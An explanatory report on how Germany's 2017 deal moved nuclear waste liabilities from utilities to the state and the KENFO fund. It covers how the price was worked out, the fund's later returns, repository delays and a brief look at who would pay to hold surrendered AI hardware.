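# Transferring end-of-life liabilities from plant operators to the state, and what it implies for surrendered AI hardware

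## What is an end-of-life liability, and what does it mean to transfer one?

An end-of-life liability is a legal duty to deal with what an asset leaves behind once it goes out of use. Mines, oil wells, landfills and nuclear power plants all create such duties. The owner of a nuclear plant must take apart a radioactive building and find a place for waste that stays hazardous for thousands of years. Normally the company that ran the plant carries the duty. A liability transfer is a contract or law that moves some or all of it to the state, usually in return for a payment. In 2017, Germany's nuclear utilities paid the state about 24 billion euros to take over the storage and disposal of their waste. Belgium capped what the energy company Engie owes for waste in a 2023 agreement.

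### What a closed nuclear plant leaves behind

The work has four stages: dismantling, packaging, interim storage and final disposal.

Dismantling means taking down the reactor and its buildings and cleaning the site. Irrek (2019), in *Financing Nuclear Decommissioning*, estimates that this takes 15 to 20 years if work starts soon after shutdown and nothing unforeseen happens. Some operators first wait for the radioactivity to decay, which makes the work easier. The wait is about 25 years in Spain, 60 in the United States and a century or more in the United Kingdom.

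Packaging means putting the spent fuel and contaminated material into containers suitable for storage and transport. The containers are then kept in interim storage, in special buildings often on the site of the old plant, until a permanent site is available. For the most radioactive waste, that is usually a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels far underground in stable rock. Building, filling and closing a repository can take from several decades to a century or more, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Ensuring the Adequacy of Funding Arrangements for Decommissioning and Radioactive Waste Management* (2021), a study of how twelve countries pay for this work. When the study was published, most of the agency's member countries had not yet chosen a repository site.

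Engineers understand the early stages much better than the late ones. Operators had shut down 192 reactors by April 2021, and although the agency counted only 16 as fully decommissioned, it describes dismantling as a maturing industry with cost benchmarks. In the United States, companies trade the duty to dismantle among themselves. Nothing similar exists for the long-term management of spent fuel. Germany divided responsibility at the same point, with the utilities keeping dismantling and packaging and the state taking over interim storage and final disposal.

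### Who pays, and why a provision is not cash

Most countries with nuclear power start from the polluter-pays principle, set out by the OECD in 1972, which holds that whoever causes pollution should bear its full cost. For nuclear power, this means that the operator pays for dismantling and waste and recovers the money through the price of electricity. The operator has to collect it early, as Irrek points out, because a plant earns nothing after it shuts. Fairness between generations is another reason to collect early, since people who never used the electricity would otherwise pay for its waste.

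A company records this duty in its accounts as a provision. The IFRS Foundation's international accounting standards define provisions as "liabilities of uncertain timing or amount". A company that records a provision of 1 billion euros has acknowledged that it owes that amount, but it need not have put that money in a bank.

By the end of 2014, the German utilities had recorded provisions of 38 billion euros for dismantling and waste. Clean Energy Wire's *Securing utility payments for the nuclear clean-up* explains that they had invested the money in assets such as power stations, whose value had become doubtful as the companies' market value fell. Irrek calculated that the long-term financial resources of RWE, one of these utilities, barely covered its long-term obligations at the end of 2016.

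The German companies still hold provisions for the stages they kept. These provisions stood at about 17.7 billion euros at the end of 2024, according to the environment ministry's cost report (Bundesumweltministerium, *Bericht über Kosten und Finanzierung der Entsorgung bestrahlter Brennelemente und radioaktiver Abfälle*, 2025). Only 4.6 billion of that is for preparing and carrying out the dismantling. Another 5.9 billion is for processing and packaging the waste, and 7.2 billion is for running the closed plants in the meantime.

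Other countries keep the money more separate from the company's ordinary business. France requires operators to earmark particular assets for the purpose and restricts how they may invest them. Switzerland, Finland and Sweden use funds outside the operator, where the money is better protected if the operator becomes insolvent.

### Discounting, and the trouble with distant costs

A cost due decades from now can be covered by investing a smaller sum today, because the investment can grow. Discounting calculates that sum, called the present value, by assuming a yearly return, called the discount rate. At a discount rate of *r*, a cost *C* due in *n* years has a present value of *C* / (1 + *r*)^*n*.

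The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of a 10 billion dollar bill due in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the sum needed today is 10 / 1.03^50, or about 2.3 billion dollars. At 5 percent it is less than 0.9 billion, and at zero it is the full 10 billion.

A small error in the rate has a large effect over such a period. If the 2.3 billion earns 2 percent a year instead of 3, it grows to only about 6.1 billion, leaving the fund 3.9 billion short even if the work costs what everyone expected. Rate changes affect companies much sooner, because accounting rules require them to revise the recorded liability when market rates move, as IASB's *IFRIC 1 Changes in Existing Decommissioning, Restoration and Similar Liabilities* (2004) sets out. Regulators can force the same revision. When Belgium and Switzerland reviewed their assumptions, their utilities had to secure billions of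 euros in new provisions.

The cost estimate is at least as uncertain as the rate. Most repositories do not yet have a site, final design or opening date, and all three depend on politics. Each project is also largely one of a kind, with few suppliers and few prices to compare. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that the funds required can differ by as much as a factor of ten between technical options or time horizons. Clean Energy Wire puts the cost of Germany's repository at 10 to 70 billion euros.

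Cost estimates are probably more often too low than too high. The auditors Warth & Klein Grant Thornton, who examined the German provisions in 2015, thought large cost increases conceivable and large savings rather unrealistic; the anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt quotes that judgement in its case for unlimited liability. The Asse II salt mine is an extreme German example. Between 1967 and 1978 its operators placed 125,787 drums and packages of low-level and intermediate-level waste there, without first proving that the site was safe in the long term. Groundwater now flows in, and the plan is to remove the waste. The disposal fees came to about 8.25 million euros. By 2016, Irrek reports, estimates for the retrieval were 4 to 6 billion euros. Asse was a test repository under mining law, so it is a poor guide to what a modern facility will cost, but it shows that large costs can emerge long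 after people thought the waste was dealt with.

Private insurance offers little help here. Insurers can price house fires because they know roughly how often houses burn, but they have no similar record for estimating the chance that a country will reject a site or change its safety rules in 2060. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that markets cannot handle this kind of uncertainty and that governments have to bear it.

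### Three duties that can move separately

An end-of-life liability contains three duties. The duty to act (*Handlungspflicht*) means doing the work, such as running a waste store. The duty to fund (*Finanzierungspflicht*) means paying the work's expected cost. The duty to top up (*Nachschusspflicht*) means paying more if the cost exceeds the estimate or the fund earns too little. All three terms appear in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2016), the German federal government's bill for the 2017 transfer.

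Suppose that a company must store some waste for 30 years. Everyone expects the store to cost 100 million euros, and in the end it costs 130 million. A contract could move any one of the duties to the state and leave the other two where they were:

| Duty that moves to the state | Runs the store | Pays the expected 100 million | Pays the extra 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Company | Company | Company |
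| Duty to act | State | Company | Company |
| Duty to fund | Company | State | Company |
| Duty to top up | Company | Company | State |
| All three | State | State | State |

A state that takes on the duty to fund will normally want payment on the day of the transfer. The base amount is the part of the price that covers the expected cost, discounted to that day. If the state also takes on the duty to top up, it can charge a risk premium.

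The German bill separated the base amount from the risk premium. An operator that paid only the base amount would pass on storage and disposal, and their ordinary costs, but would still be liable for overruns. If the fund looked likely to run short within the next ten years, a federal office would demand more money from that operator. Paying the risk premium as well would end this liability. "Transferring the liability" can therefore describe either arrangement, but only the one that includes the premium frees the company from later costs.

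### Why each side might want a transfer

A full transfer replaces a company's open-ended debt with a known price. Much of that debt depends on decisions the company doesn't control. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency observes that nuclear operators don't control the timing of the solution for their waste in any of its member countries, although timing strongly affects how much money they need. Once a company has paid for its release, later changes to the site, safety rules or discount rate don't affect what it owes.

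The state's main concern is that the company will no longer exist when the costs fall due. A plant's income ends just as the costs of dismantling and disposal begin, as the German government described in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Nachhaftung für Rückbau- und Entsorgungskosten im Kernenergiebereich* (2015), an earlier bill on the liability of parent companies. Over the following decades, the company may go bankrupt or restructure. When the utility E.ON planned to spin off its nuclear business, the law at the time would have ended its liability for the new company after five years, according to Clean Energy Wire.

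If a private operator ceases to exist, its waste remains and the state becomes responsible for it. A government that leaves the whole liability with the operator therefore still bears part of the risk, and receives nothing in return. Cash from a company that is solvent today can be worth more to the state than a larger promise from a company that may not last.

This is a good argument for collecting the money early, but a weaker one for giving up the right to ask for more. A state can move the money into an outside fund and still hold the operator responsible for any shortfall. Irrek notes that most outside funds in Europe work this way, and writes that the German lump sum "severely violates the Polluter Pays Principle" because the utilities will not bear any costs above it.

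The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency argues instead that the polluter-pays principle makes sense only where the polluter knows and controls the cost. The government decides how, where and when to dispose of highly radioactive waste, so it should also take on the financial responsibility, provided that the operator transfers its money for this too. Taxpayers would then be liable only for risks from decisions made after the transfer.

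The point about control is persuasive, but the claim about taxpayers goes too far. A cost estimate can already be wrong when the parties sign, and a state that has agreed to cover any shortfall pays for that error too. A fair price for releasing the company must reflect how far costs could exceed the estimate and how likely the company was to survive long enough to pay the difference.

### Why the question arises for AI

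Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would require the specialised chips that train and run AI systems to be moved to monitored sites or destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one such agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under such an agreement, many owners might go on using their chips under inspection. Chips that owners had to hand over for storage or destruction would be surrendered AI hardware, and they would need a custodian, the body that physically holds them. The halt in the draft could last for decades, and would require someone to guard the hardware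 or destroy it under supervision, someone to pay the expected cost, and someone to cover any overrun.

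## What did Germany's utilities buy in 2017, and how was the price worked out?

On 3 July 2017, Germany's nuclear utilities paid about 24.1 billion euros into a new public fund, KENFO, which invests the money and reimburses the state for nuclear waste storage and disposal. The Bundesumweltministerium divides the payment into two parts. A base amount of about 17.9 billion euros moved responsibility for interim storage and final disposal to the state. A risk premium of about 6.2 billion euros ended the utilities' duty to top up the fund.

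### From the stress test to the payment

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government set a 2022 deadline for closing the country's nuclear plants. E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall ran the plants. Their earnings from conventional power stations had fallen steeply, and outsiders could not easily tell whether their provisions were large enough. Clean Energy Wire reports that the federal court of auditors warned in 2011 that the government lacked the expertise to judge whether they were. The researchers Bettina Meyer and Swantje Küchler found that provisions came to 1,300 euros per kilowatt of capacity at RWE and 2,000 at Vattenfall, with no clear reason for the difference.

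In 2015 the economics ministry hired the auditors Warth & Klein Grant Thornton to examine the provisions, then 38.3 billion euros. The results of this "stress test" came out on 10 October. The ministry concluded that the companies had set aside enough, although the test also showed that costs could far exceed the provisions, as Business Recorder reported. Both findings can be true, because the provisions could be sufficient if investment returns and cost growth matched the companies' assumptions, and far too small otherwise. The companies took the result as proof that they could bear the full cost, according to Financial Tribune.

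Four days later, the government decided to set up a commission on how to secure the money. The Commission to Review the Financing for the Phase-out of Nuclear Energy (KFK in German) had 19 members from government, industry and civil society. It had to make sure that the polluters paid and stayed in business. At the time, the operators bore the cost of final disposal, while the state was responsible for providing the repository. In its unanimous report of 27 April 2016, the commission recommended that whoever carries out a stage of the work should also be responsible for securing the money for it.

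The KFK proposed that the utilities hand over their provisions for storage and disposal, worth 17.2 billion euros at the end of 2014, plus a surcharge of about 35 percent. The government put this into a bill in November 2016, and the governing parties and the Greens introduced a parallel bill with the same price in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The economist Heinz-J. Bontrup was one of the experts who advised against it. His *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2016) urged parliament to reject both the KFK's report and the bill as one-sided. Parliament passed the law in December by a large majority.

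The law could take effect only once the European Commission had cleared it under EU state aid rules, which it did on 16 June 2017. Later that month, the economics ministry and the four utilities signed a contract confirming the terms. The lawyers Davies, Kassow and Wilhelm point out that parliament can change a law by itself, whereas changing a contract requires both sides to agree. The contract therefore gave the companies some protection against a future government that might want more money. In return, the state could use it to settle other disputes, because the law allowed the contract to include the withdrawal of lawsuits.

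### What moved and what stayed

Two state-owned companies now do the state's part of the work. BGZ runs interim storage, and BGE is responsible for final disposal.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling | Utilities | Utilities |
| Packaging | Utilities | Utilities |
| Interim storage | BGZ | Federal budget, with reimbursement from KENFO |
| Final disposal | BGE | Federal budget, with reimbursement from KENFO |

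The *Gesetz zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2017) transferred the duties in stages. KENFO took on the duty to fund final disposal as soon as an operator paid the base amount. The duty to manage the waste passes later, as the operator hands it over. BGZ took over the stores for spent fuel at the start of 2019 and most stores for other waste a year later. The utilities had to give BGZ the buildings free of charge.

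BGZ has to take responsibility for waste only if it meets acceptance criteria set by law. Spent fuel must come in casks that the supervisory authority has confirmed are suitable for the particular storage facility. Waste that gives off little heat must meet most of the requirements for Konrad, a repository that BGE is building for this type of waste. Operators must also hand over the records that the repository will need. They may not pass on rubble or other material that is clean enough for release from radiation controls.

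For low-heat waste, the criteria are the ones in force when the law took effect. If the requirements for Konrad become stricter, the state will probably have to pay for any repackaging, but an operator that fails to meet the original criteria remains responsible. BGZ can temporarily keep the operator's unfinished waste in suitable closed containers, but the operator must package it properly without delay. If it doesn't, BGZ can have the work done at the operator's expense.

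The law also requires the utilities to start dismantling their plants without delay, so they can no longer choose to wait for the radioactivity to decay. Regulators can grant temporary exceptions only for parts of a plant, and only for radiation protection. Starting early makes the work harder, but it shortens the period in which a company could fail before finishing.

The state bears the remaining risk that KENFO runs out of money. The fund has to make the utilities' payment last until the end of the century. It may not borrow, and apart from a short start-up loan in 2017, the federal government may not put money into it. The fund closes if its money runs out, and the state keeps anything left at the end. If the fund closed early, the state would still have to look after the waste. The federal budget, which already pays the bills first, would go on paying them without reimbursement.

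### Why parent companies remain liable

The stages that stayed with the utilities still depend on the companies' survival. The Bundesumweltministerium expects the companies to spend their 17.7 billion euros of provisions over about 20 years. The 2017 law relies on parent companies' liability and yearly checks rather than requiring the utilities to turn these provisions into cash.

The plant operators' parent companies had generally agreed to cover their losses, but the federal government warned in its bill that no law required the parents to keep these agreements. A group could restructure and leave an insolvent subsidiary with the liability. Vattenfall had already ended a control agreement with its German subsidiary in 2012, and E.ON had planned to spin off its nuclear business. The remedy was a law making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' obligations, which the economics minister,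 Sigmar Gabriel, called the "parents are liable for their children" law.

The rule covers any company that owns at least half of an operator, holds at least half of the votes or controls it in some other way. If the operator becomes insolvent or firmly refuses to pay, the authorities can demand the money from the parent without first exhausting their legal options against the operator. Where an operator has several parents, each is liable for the full amount.

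A parent company that controlled an operator on 1 June 2016 stays liable even if it later sells the operator, dissolves it or otherwise gives up control. The liability ends when the operator has no more payments to make, or at the latest when all of its waste is in a federal repository and the repository has closed.

This prevents a group from escaping liability through restructuring, but the guarantee doesn't help if the whole group fails. The yearly checks are meant to catch such problems early. Each operator has to send a federal office a breakdown of its provisions, the years in which it expects to spend them and the liquid funds it will have by then. An independent auditor checks the figures against the company's accounts, and the government reports to parliament. If auditors find the provisions too low, the company must increase them. The maximum fine for withholding information is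 100,000 euros, which is light for companies of this size.

### Calculating the base amount

The calculation began with the utilities' own accounts. At the end of 2014, they held provisions of 17.2 billion euros for the tasks that the state was to take over. Warth & Klein Grant Thornton then updated the figure to the end of 2016, and the Bundesregierung set out the steps in its bill:

| Step | Million euros |
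|---|---|
| Provisions at the end of 2014 | 17,200 |
| Interest for two years at 4.58 percent | +1,594 |
| Work that the utilities paid for in 2015 and 2016 | −939 |
| Later payment dates for disposal containers | −540 |
| Interim storage costs moved to the state's side | +442 |
| Interim storage costs taken off the state's side | −368 |
| Base amount at the end of 2016 | 17,389 |

The auditors added interest because the future bills were two years closer, which left less time for investments to grow. They subtracted the cost of work the utilities had already paid for.

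The other corrections came from defining exactly which tasks belonged to the companies and which to the state. For example, the KFK had counted the containers for final disposal on the state's side because their costs arise at the repository. For simplicity, it had assumed that these costs would fall due at the same time as the repository's other costs. On average they fall due later, and correcting the dates alone lowered the price by 540 million euros.

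The law then divided the total among 25 reactors, including some that had closed long before. The largest bill, for the Emsland plant, was about 1.5 billion euros, including the premium. The smallest, for a research reactor in Karlsruhe, was about 10 million.

### Why the published totals differ

Totals of 23.3, 23.6, 23.7 and 24.1 billion euros all appear in official documents or press reports on the transfer. The main reason is that they value it at different dates:

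| Source of the figure | Valuation date | Base amount (billion euros) | Risk premium (billion euros) | Total (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFK proposal, April 2016 | End of 2014 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 23.3 |
| Law, January 2017 | End of 2016, provisional | 17.39 | 6.17 | 23.56 |
| Regulation, June 2017 | End of 2016, final | 17.53 | 6.22 | 23.75 |
| Actual payment, July 2017 | Mid-2017 | 17.9 | 6.2 | 24.1 |

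When parliament passed the law, the figures for the utilities' spending in 2015 and 2016 were still partly estimates. The economics ministry replaced the estimates with audited figures in June 2017, through the *Verordnung zur Änderung des Anhangs 2 des Entsorgungsfondsgesetzes* (2017), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. The base amount rose by about 140 million euros, which suggests that the utilities had spent that much less than expected and so had more work left to do.

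The rest is interest, which the law charged at 4.58 percent a year on the base amount from 1 January 2017 until the due date of 1 July. Half a year's interest on 17.53 billion euros is about 0.4 billion, which brings the base amount to 17.9 billion. Operators could deduct any storage or disposal costs they had paid themselves in those months. The premium carried no interest if they paid it on time. Since 1 July was a Saturday, the money arrived the following Monday.

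### How the discount rate shaped the price

The base amount depends on three assumptions from the utilities' accounts: investments would earn 4.58 percent a year, general inflation would be 1.6 percent, and nuclear costs would rise by a further 1.97 percent. Using the same figures, the Bundesumweltministerium estimates that the whole clean-up, including the utilities' share, will cost about 170 billion euros by 2099.

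The German government did not explain in its bill how the two growth rates combine. The standard method is to multiply the growth factors, which gives cost growth of about 3.6 percent a year (1.016 × 1.0197 ≈ 1.036). Adding the rates gives almost the same result, 3.57 percent.

A cost *C* in 2017 prices that falls due in *n* years therefore requires a payment in 2017 of

*C* × (1.016 × 1.0197)^*n* / 1.0458^*n*

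Suppose part of the repository would cost 1 billion euros in 2017 prices and is due to be paid for in 2060, 43 years after the utilities' payment. By then, the cost will have grown to about 4.58 billion euros. One euro invested at 4.58 percent a year will have grown to about 6.86 euros, so the fund needs 4.58 billion / 6.86, or about 0.67 billion euros, in 2017.

If the investments earn only 3.7 percent, one euro grows to about 4.77 euros. The fund then needs 0.96 billion euros, which is 44 percent more. That increase is larger than the 35.47 percent risk premium. Adding the growth rates instead of multiplying them would change the two amounts to 0.66 and 0.95 billion euros, but the increase would still be 44 percent.

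Underestimating cost growth has a similar effect. If nuclear costs rise 2.97 percent a year faster than inflation instead of 1.97, and investments earn the full 4.58 percent, the fund needs about 1.02 billion euros. Investment returns then barely keep up with rising costs, so paying early saves nothing.

These effects are large because the low price depends on a small margin lasting for decades. Under the official assumptions, the invested money outgrows the costs by a little less than 1 percent a year. The 2060 example exaggerates the danger for the fund as a whole, because many of its bills fall due sooner, including yearly bills for interim storage. A low return causes a smaller shortfall in money that KENFO spends early.

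### What the risk premium can absorb

The premium was meant to cover the risks of higher costs and lower returns. Its rate comes from a formula in the regulation of June 2017, 23.3 / 17.2 − 100 percent, which gives 35.465 percent. The ministry rounded this up to 35.47 percent in the published table. The utilities' provisions at the end of 2014 were 17.2 billion euros, and 23.3 billion euros is what the federal government described as the costs of storage and disposal at the same date.

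The bill does not specify which year's prices the 23.3 billion euros are in. The figure is probably the expected costs in 2014 prices, before future price rises and discounting. Under the official assumptions, costs of that size would have a present value of 17.2 billion euros if they fell due after about 32 years on average. That average is plausible for work that begins now and runs to the end of the century. It also supports reading the 1.97 percent as coming on top of inflation. If the 1.97 percent already included inflation, the average would be only about 12 years, much too early for a repository that does not yet have a site.

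If this reading is right, the premium brought the utilities' payment up to the full expected cost at current prices, so KENFO's investments need to grow only as fast as the costs do. This lowers the return KENFO needs from 4.58 percent to about 3.6 percent. Alternatively, if KENFO earns 4.58 percent, the work can cost 35 percent more than expected. The premium cannot fully cover both a lower return and higher costs. At a return of 3.7 percent, most of it would be used up, leaving little for cost overruns.

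The formula therefore offers a real margin of safety, but it does not measure the risk. It compares two cost figures from 2014, and neither reflects how likely an overrun is or how large it could be, which are the questions an insurer would normally start from.

### Could the utilities have paid more?

The utilities objected strongly when the KFK published its proposal, but they remained open to an agreement. In a joint statement, EnBW's *Energy companies are ready for a joint solution*, they called the premium "huge" and said it was more than they could afford. They had been willing to accept some premium and had shown the KFK their finances. They also insisted that their provisions, by then more than 40 billion euros, were conservative and already covered all possible risks.

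The utilities' two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the provisions really covered every risk, the duty to top up would have cost the utilities nothing, and they would have had no reason to pay to end it. The premium was optional, and an operator could postpone it until the end of 2022. It could also arrange to pay the total in instalments until the end of 2026.

The utilities paid the full premium on the first due date, which suggests that they valued their release at 6.2 billion euros or more and could afford it. Paying later would have cost them 4.58 percent interest a year, and instalments also required security such as a bank guarantee. If they had not paid the premium, the duty to top up would have stayed with the group through later restructurings. Even a company that received part of a parent's business in a spin-off could have become liable for it. The early payment is therefore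 good evidence that the utilities wanted to be free of the liability, but weaker evidence of how much more they could have paid.

The KFK based the premium partly on what the companies could bear, rather than seeking the highest possible price. In Clean Energy Wire's report on the proposal, co-chairman Jürgen Trittin denied that it let the utilities off lightly, but said the KFK also had to secure their survival. His colleague Matthias Platzeck added, "It's wise not to slaughter the cow that you are planning on milking". The state still needed the companies to pay for dismantling and packaging. Charging them too much for the waste could have left them unable to do so, and the state might then have had to pay for those stages too.

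EU rules on state aid prevented the state from waiving the premium to help the utilities, because a company that pays too little to shed a liability gains an advantage over its competitors. The German government noted in its bill that these rules required adequate payment for the risks the state was taking over.

*EC Clears Creation Of €24 Billion Public Fund For Handling Radwaste* (Kraev, 2017) reports that the European Commission concluded the transfer involved state aid but approved it, finding the aid proportionate and its distortion of competition limited. The transfer's main purpose was to bring the money into public hands and protect it from changes in the operators' finances. Germany had argued that it might otherwise have to cover the entire cost if the operators got into financial difficulty.

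The approval does not mean the price was high enough. State aid, by definition, gives a company an advantage it would not have had under normal market conditions, so the Commission's finding implies that the utilities received one. The Commission accepted this because leaving the money with companies that might fail could have been worse for the public. The payment was based on the best cost estimates available at the time, as Davies and colleagues note, and Germany had not yet chosen a site for the repository.

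## Has the German price proved high enough?

KENFO paid all its bills on time in 2025. At the end of that year its investments were worth about 25.6 billion euros, slightly more than the 24.1 billion that the utilities had paid in. But most of the spending is still decades away, and the search for a repository site is at least 15 years late. According to the most detailed outside study of the fund, KENFO needs either a much higher return than it is aiming for or a large payment from taxpayers.

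### What KENFO has earned

KENFO lost money in 2022 and has had good years since:

| Period | Total return (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | −12.2 |
| 2023 | 11.1 |
| 2024 | 9.4 |
| 2025 | 6.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 7.9 |

Awawda and Wimmers's *Delays and Deferrals in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2024, revised December 2025) gives the results up to 2024. Later results are in Universal Asset Owners' *KENFO's 29% Private Markets Target Faces a €2.8 Billion Liquidity Test* (2026), which draws on the fund's annual report and a press release.

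The loss in 2022 still lowers KENFO's average return, which was only about 3.2 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. By the end of 2025, the fund had paid out about 5.2 billion euros since its start and still held 25.6 billion, so it had gained roughly 6.7 billion on the original 24.1 billion. If it made the payments at an even pace, its return over that whole period was also about 3.2 percent a year.

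KENFO's investments rose to about 28 billion euros in the first half of 2026, which lifted its average return since 2017 to about 4 percent a year. Private Equity Wire's *Germany’s Kenfo to up private markets allocation to 30%* puts the total gain at about 8.8 billion euros, which fits this estimate. The rise moved KENFO from below its target to roughly on it, but a bad half-year could reverse that.

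KENFO's target is the average yearly return it needs to cover the expected costs until 2099, so it rises when cost estimates go up or markets fall. It began at 3.7 percent in 2017, reached 4.11 percent in 2024 and stood at 3.97 percent at the end of 2025. Over 30 years, the increase from 3.7 to 3.97 percent means that each euro has to grow to a sum about 8 percent larger. The target is still well below the 4.58 percent that the government used to calculate the base amount, so by KENFO's own reckoning the risk premium still provides some protection.

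To earn its target return, KENFO plans to hold about 30 percent of its money in infrastructure, property, private companies and private loans. These made up 14.3 percent at the end of 2025. The fund had promised them another 2.8 billion euros, which the investment managers can call in when they need it. Because KENFO is not allowed to borrow, it may have to sell shares or bonds at low prices if a call and a large waste bill arrive during a market slump.

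### Why a critic finds a return of only 1 percent

Heinz-J. Bontrup, the economist who advised parliament against the transfer in 2016, published a study of KENFO's accounts in November 2026. According to the press release, idw's *KENFO-Fonds* (2026), he calculates an average return on equity of 1 percent from 2017 to 2025. By his figures, the fund earned about 2.37 billion euros from its investments, or 2.01 billion after expenses, and paid out about 5.2 billion. He concludes that the money will probably run out before 2099.

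Bontrup's figure of 2.01 billion euros is about 4.7 billion below the 6.7 billion gain implied by the portfolio's market value. The difference is probably due to unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of investments that KENFO has not sold. German accounting rules generally exclude such gains from a year's profit. KENFO also holds investments through a master fund, where gains can build up without appearing as income in KENFO's own accounts.

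KENFO's annual result and its total return can move in opposite directions. Geschwill (2026) reports in *Kenfo fährt Rekordergebnis ein* that the annual result rose by 65.6 percent in 2025, while the total return fell from 9.4 to 6.2 percent.

Market value is the better guide to whether KENFO can pay its bills, because the fund can sell what it owns. Bontrup's more cautious figure has some merit, since unrealised gains can disappear in a year like 2022. But his comparison of earnings with payouts is weaker evidence than it looks, because KENFO is supposed to use up its capital by the end of the century and so will have to pay out more than it earns at some point. Bontrup also objects that KENFO mostly trailed the DAX, Germany's main share index, but a fund that plans to keep 38 percent of its money in bonds and similar investments will often do so when shares do well.

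Inflation is a more serious problem for the fund than either measure of its return suggests. Awawda and Wimmers put average inflation over the most recent five years at 3.7 percent, against the 1.6 percent assumed in the 2017 price, so prices are about 11 percent higher than planned. If nuclear costs have risen at least in line with other prices, KENFO's future bills are about 11 percent larger too. That increase is nearly a third of the 35 percent cost overrun that the premium could have absorbed if investments earned 4.58 percent.

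### Why the repository is running late

Germany's law on choosing a repository site set 2031 as the target. In 2016, before the utilities paid, an expert commission on nuclear waste concluded that this date could not be met. BGE, which runs the search, said in 2022 that it expected a decision in 2046 at the earliest and perhaps only in 2068. A 2024 report for BASE, the federal regulator, gave 2074 as the most optimistic date.

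The search has three phases. BGE first narrows the whole country down to a few regions, which it now plans to propose at the end of 2027. It then explores them from the surface, which should take 10 to 12 years. Finally, it investigates the best sites underground. Boreholes would take five or six years, while exploratory mines could take 12 to 23, so this choice alone could move the date by more than a decade. Parliament has to approve the regions or sites at the end of each phase.

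After a site is chosen, licensing and building the repository could take another 30 to 60 years, according to one estimate that Awawda and Wimmers cite. The 2015 cost study behind the utilities' payment assumed that the repository would be sealed by 2098. It also used a design for Gorleben, a salt dome in Lower Saxony that BGE ruled out in 2020.

Postponing the bill barely reduces it in today's money, because KENFO's target return of about 4 percent is only slightly above the official cost growth of about 3.6 percent. BGZ also has to keep storing the waste in the meantime, which adds expense.

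BGZ expects to spend an average of 312.5 million euros a year operating its stores from 2026 to 2030. At that rate, a delay from 2031 to 2046 would cost about 4.7 billion euros before price rises, and a delay to 2068 about 11.6 billion. These figures probably overstate the operating cost, because they include the stores for low-heat waste, which can close once Konrad has taken their contents. But they also leave out new buildings, equipment and containers.

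Containers could become a large expense. Their storage licences run for 40 years, and the first expire in the early 2030s. BGZ may then have to refurbish or replace the containers. This requires a hot cell, a heavily shielded room where workers handle radioactive material by remote control, and Germany has none large enough. Awawda and Wimmers assume that each replacement container will cost about 2 million euros. They expect rounds of replacement at the Biblis and Neckarwestheim sites in 2032, 2072 and 2112, so longer storage can mean paying for another complete set.

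The stores also need investment because many have relied on services from the old power plants next to them, which the utilities are dismantling. The Bundesumweltministerium reports that BGZ plans to spend 530 million euros by 2030 so that the stores can run on their own.

### What the official cost figures show

The ministry can give a fairly complete estimate for Konrad, the repository for low-heat waste:

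| Stage | Cost (billion euros) |
|---|---|
| Planning and exploration, 1977–2007 | 0.9 |
| Construction, 2008–2029 | 5.8 |
| Operation for 30 years | 5.0 |
| Closure | 1.3 |
| Total | At least 13.0 |

KENFO has to pay only part of this. Some of the spending came before 2017, and nuclear power plants account for only 64.4 percent of the construction costs. Other waste producers, such as research centres, industry and hospitals, account for the rest. About 8.3 billion euros of spending remained after 2024. If the same share applies to operation and closure, KENFO would pay about 5.3 billion of it, or a fifth of what it held at the end of 2025.

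No comparable estimate exists for highly radioactive waste. When parliament considered the site-selection law, the bill's backers put the cost of the search at about 2 billion euros, but they based this on the text of the law rather than a project plan. The ministry now considers a reliable estimate impossible. It expects a first figure for the surface exploration once BGE has proposed its regions. BGE had spent 232 million euros on the search by the end of 2024 and plans to spend another 215 million by 2027. These figures are a poor basis for estimating the cost of drilling or digging at several sites.

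Such estimates can quickly become outdated, as happened with Morsleben, a former East German repository. The federal budget pays for Morsleben, so its costs do not affect KENFO. In 2007, planners expected its closure to cost 1.2 billion euros, give or take 30 percent. The ministry adjusted that estimate for construction prices and arrived at 3.7 billion. Even measured from the top of the 2007 range, the estimate grew by about 5 percent a year, compared with the 3.6 percent the government assumed when it priced the transfer.

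### Simulating 300,000 timetables

In the journal *Energy Policy*, Awawda and Wimmers (2026), in *The Financial Risks of Delays in Nuclear Waste Disposal*, estimated what the delays mean for KENFO. They started with a simple condition: the fund must be able to pay each year's costs until the work is finished. If *F* is the fund's value at the end of a year, *r* its return and *C* the year's costs, then

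*F* this year = *F* last year × (1 + *r*) − *C* this year

With 25.6 billion euros and yearly bills of 823 million, as in 2025, the fund needs a return of 3.2 percent to keep its value. As the bills grow, the fund will shrink unless it earns more.

The model also requires that each year's costs not exceed the cash, bonds and other easily sold assets that KENFO held a year earlier. Awawda and Wimmers assume that these assets fall over time from about 70 percent of the fund to 40 percent.

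The simulation of when the bills might arrive used BGE's own list of things that could delay the search, each with a range of probabilities and a range of possible delays. Each of the 300,000 runs drew values from these ranges, chose between the shorter and longer versions of both exploration phases with equal probability, and added up the time. The earliest simulated decision on a site came in 2043, the latest in 2072, and half came by 2058. In these runs, the repository then closed between 2093 and 2120.

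For each timetable, Awawda and Wimmers calculated the lowest constant return that would keep the fund solvent. They also calculated how much extra money it would have needed at the end of 2024 if it earned only 3.7 percent a year:

| Scenario | Repository closes | Return needed (percent) | Or extra money needed (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal timetable, with a site by 2031 | 2080 | 5.56 | 11.25 |
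| Delayed site | 2093–2120 | 5.91–6.35 | 17.79–29.01 |
| Delayed site and a new central store | 2120–2180 | 5.54–6.63 | 24.61–31.07 |

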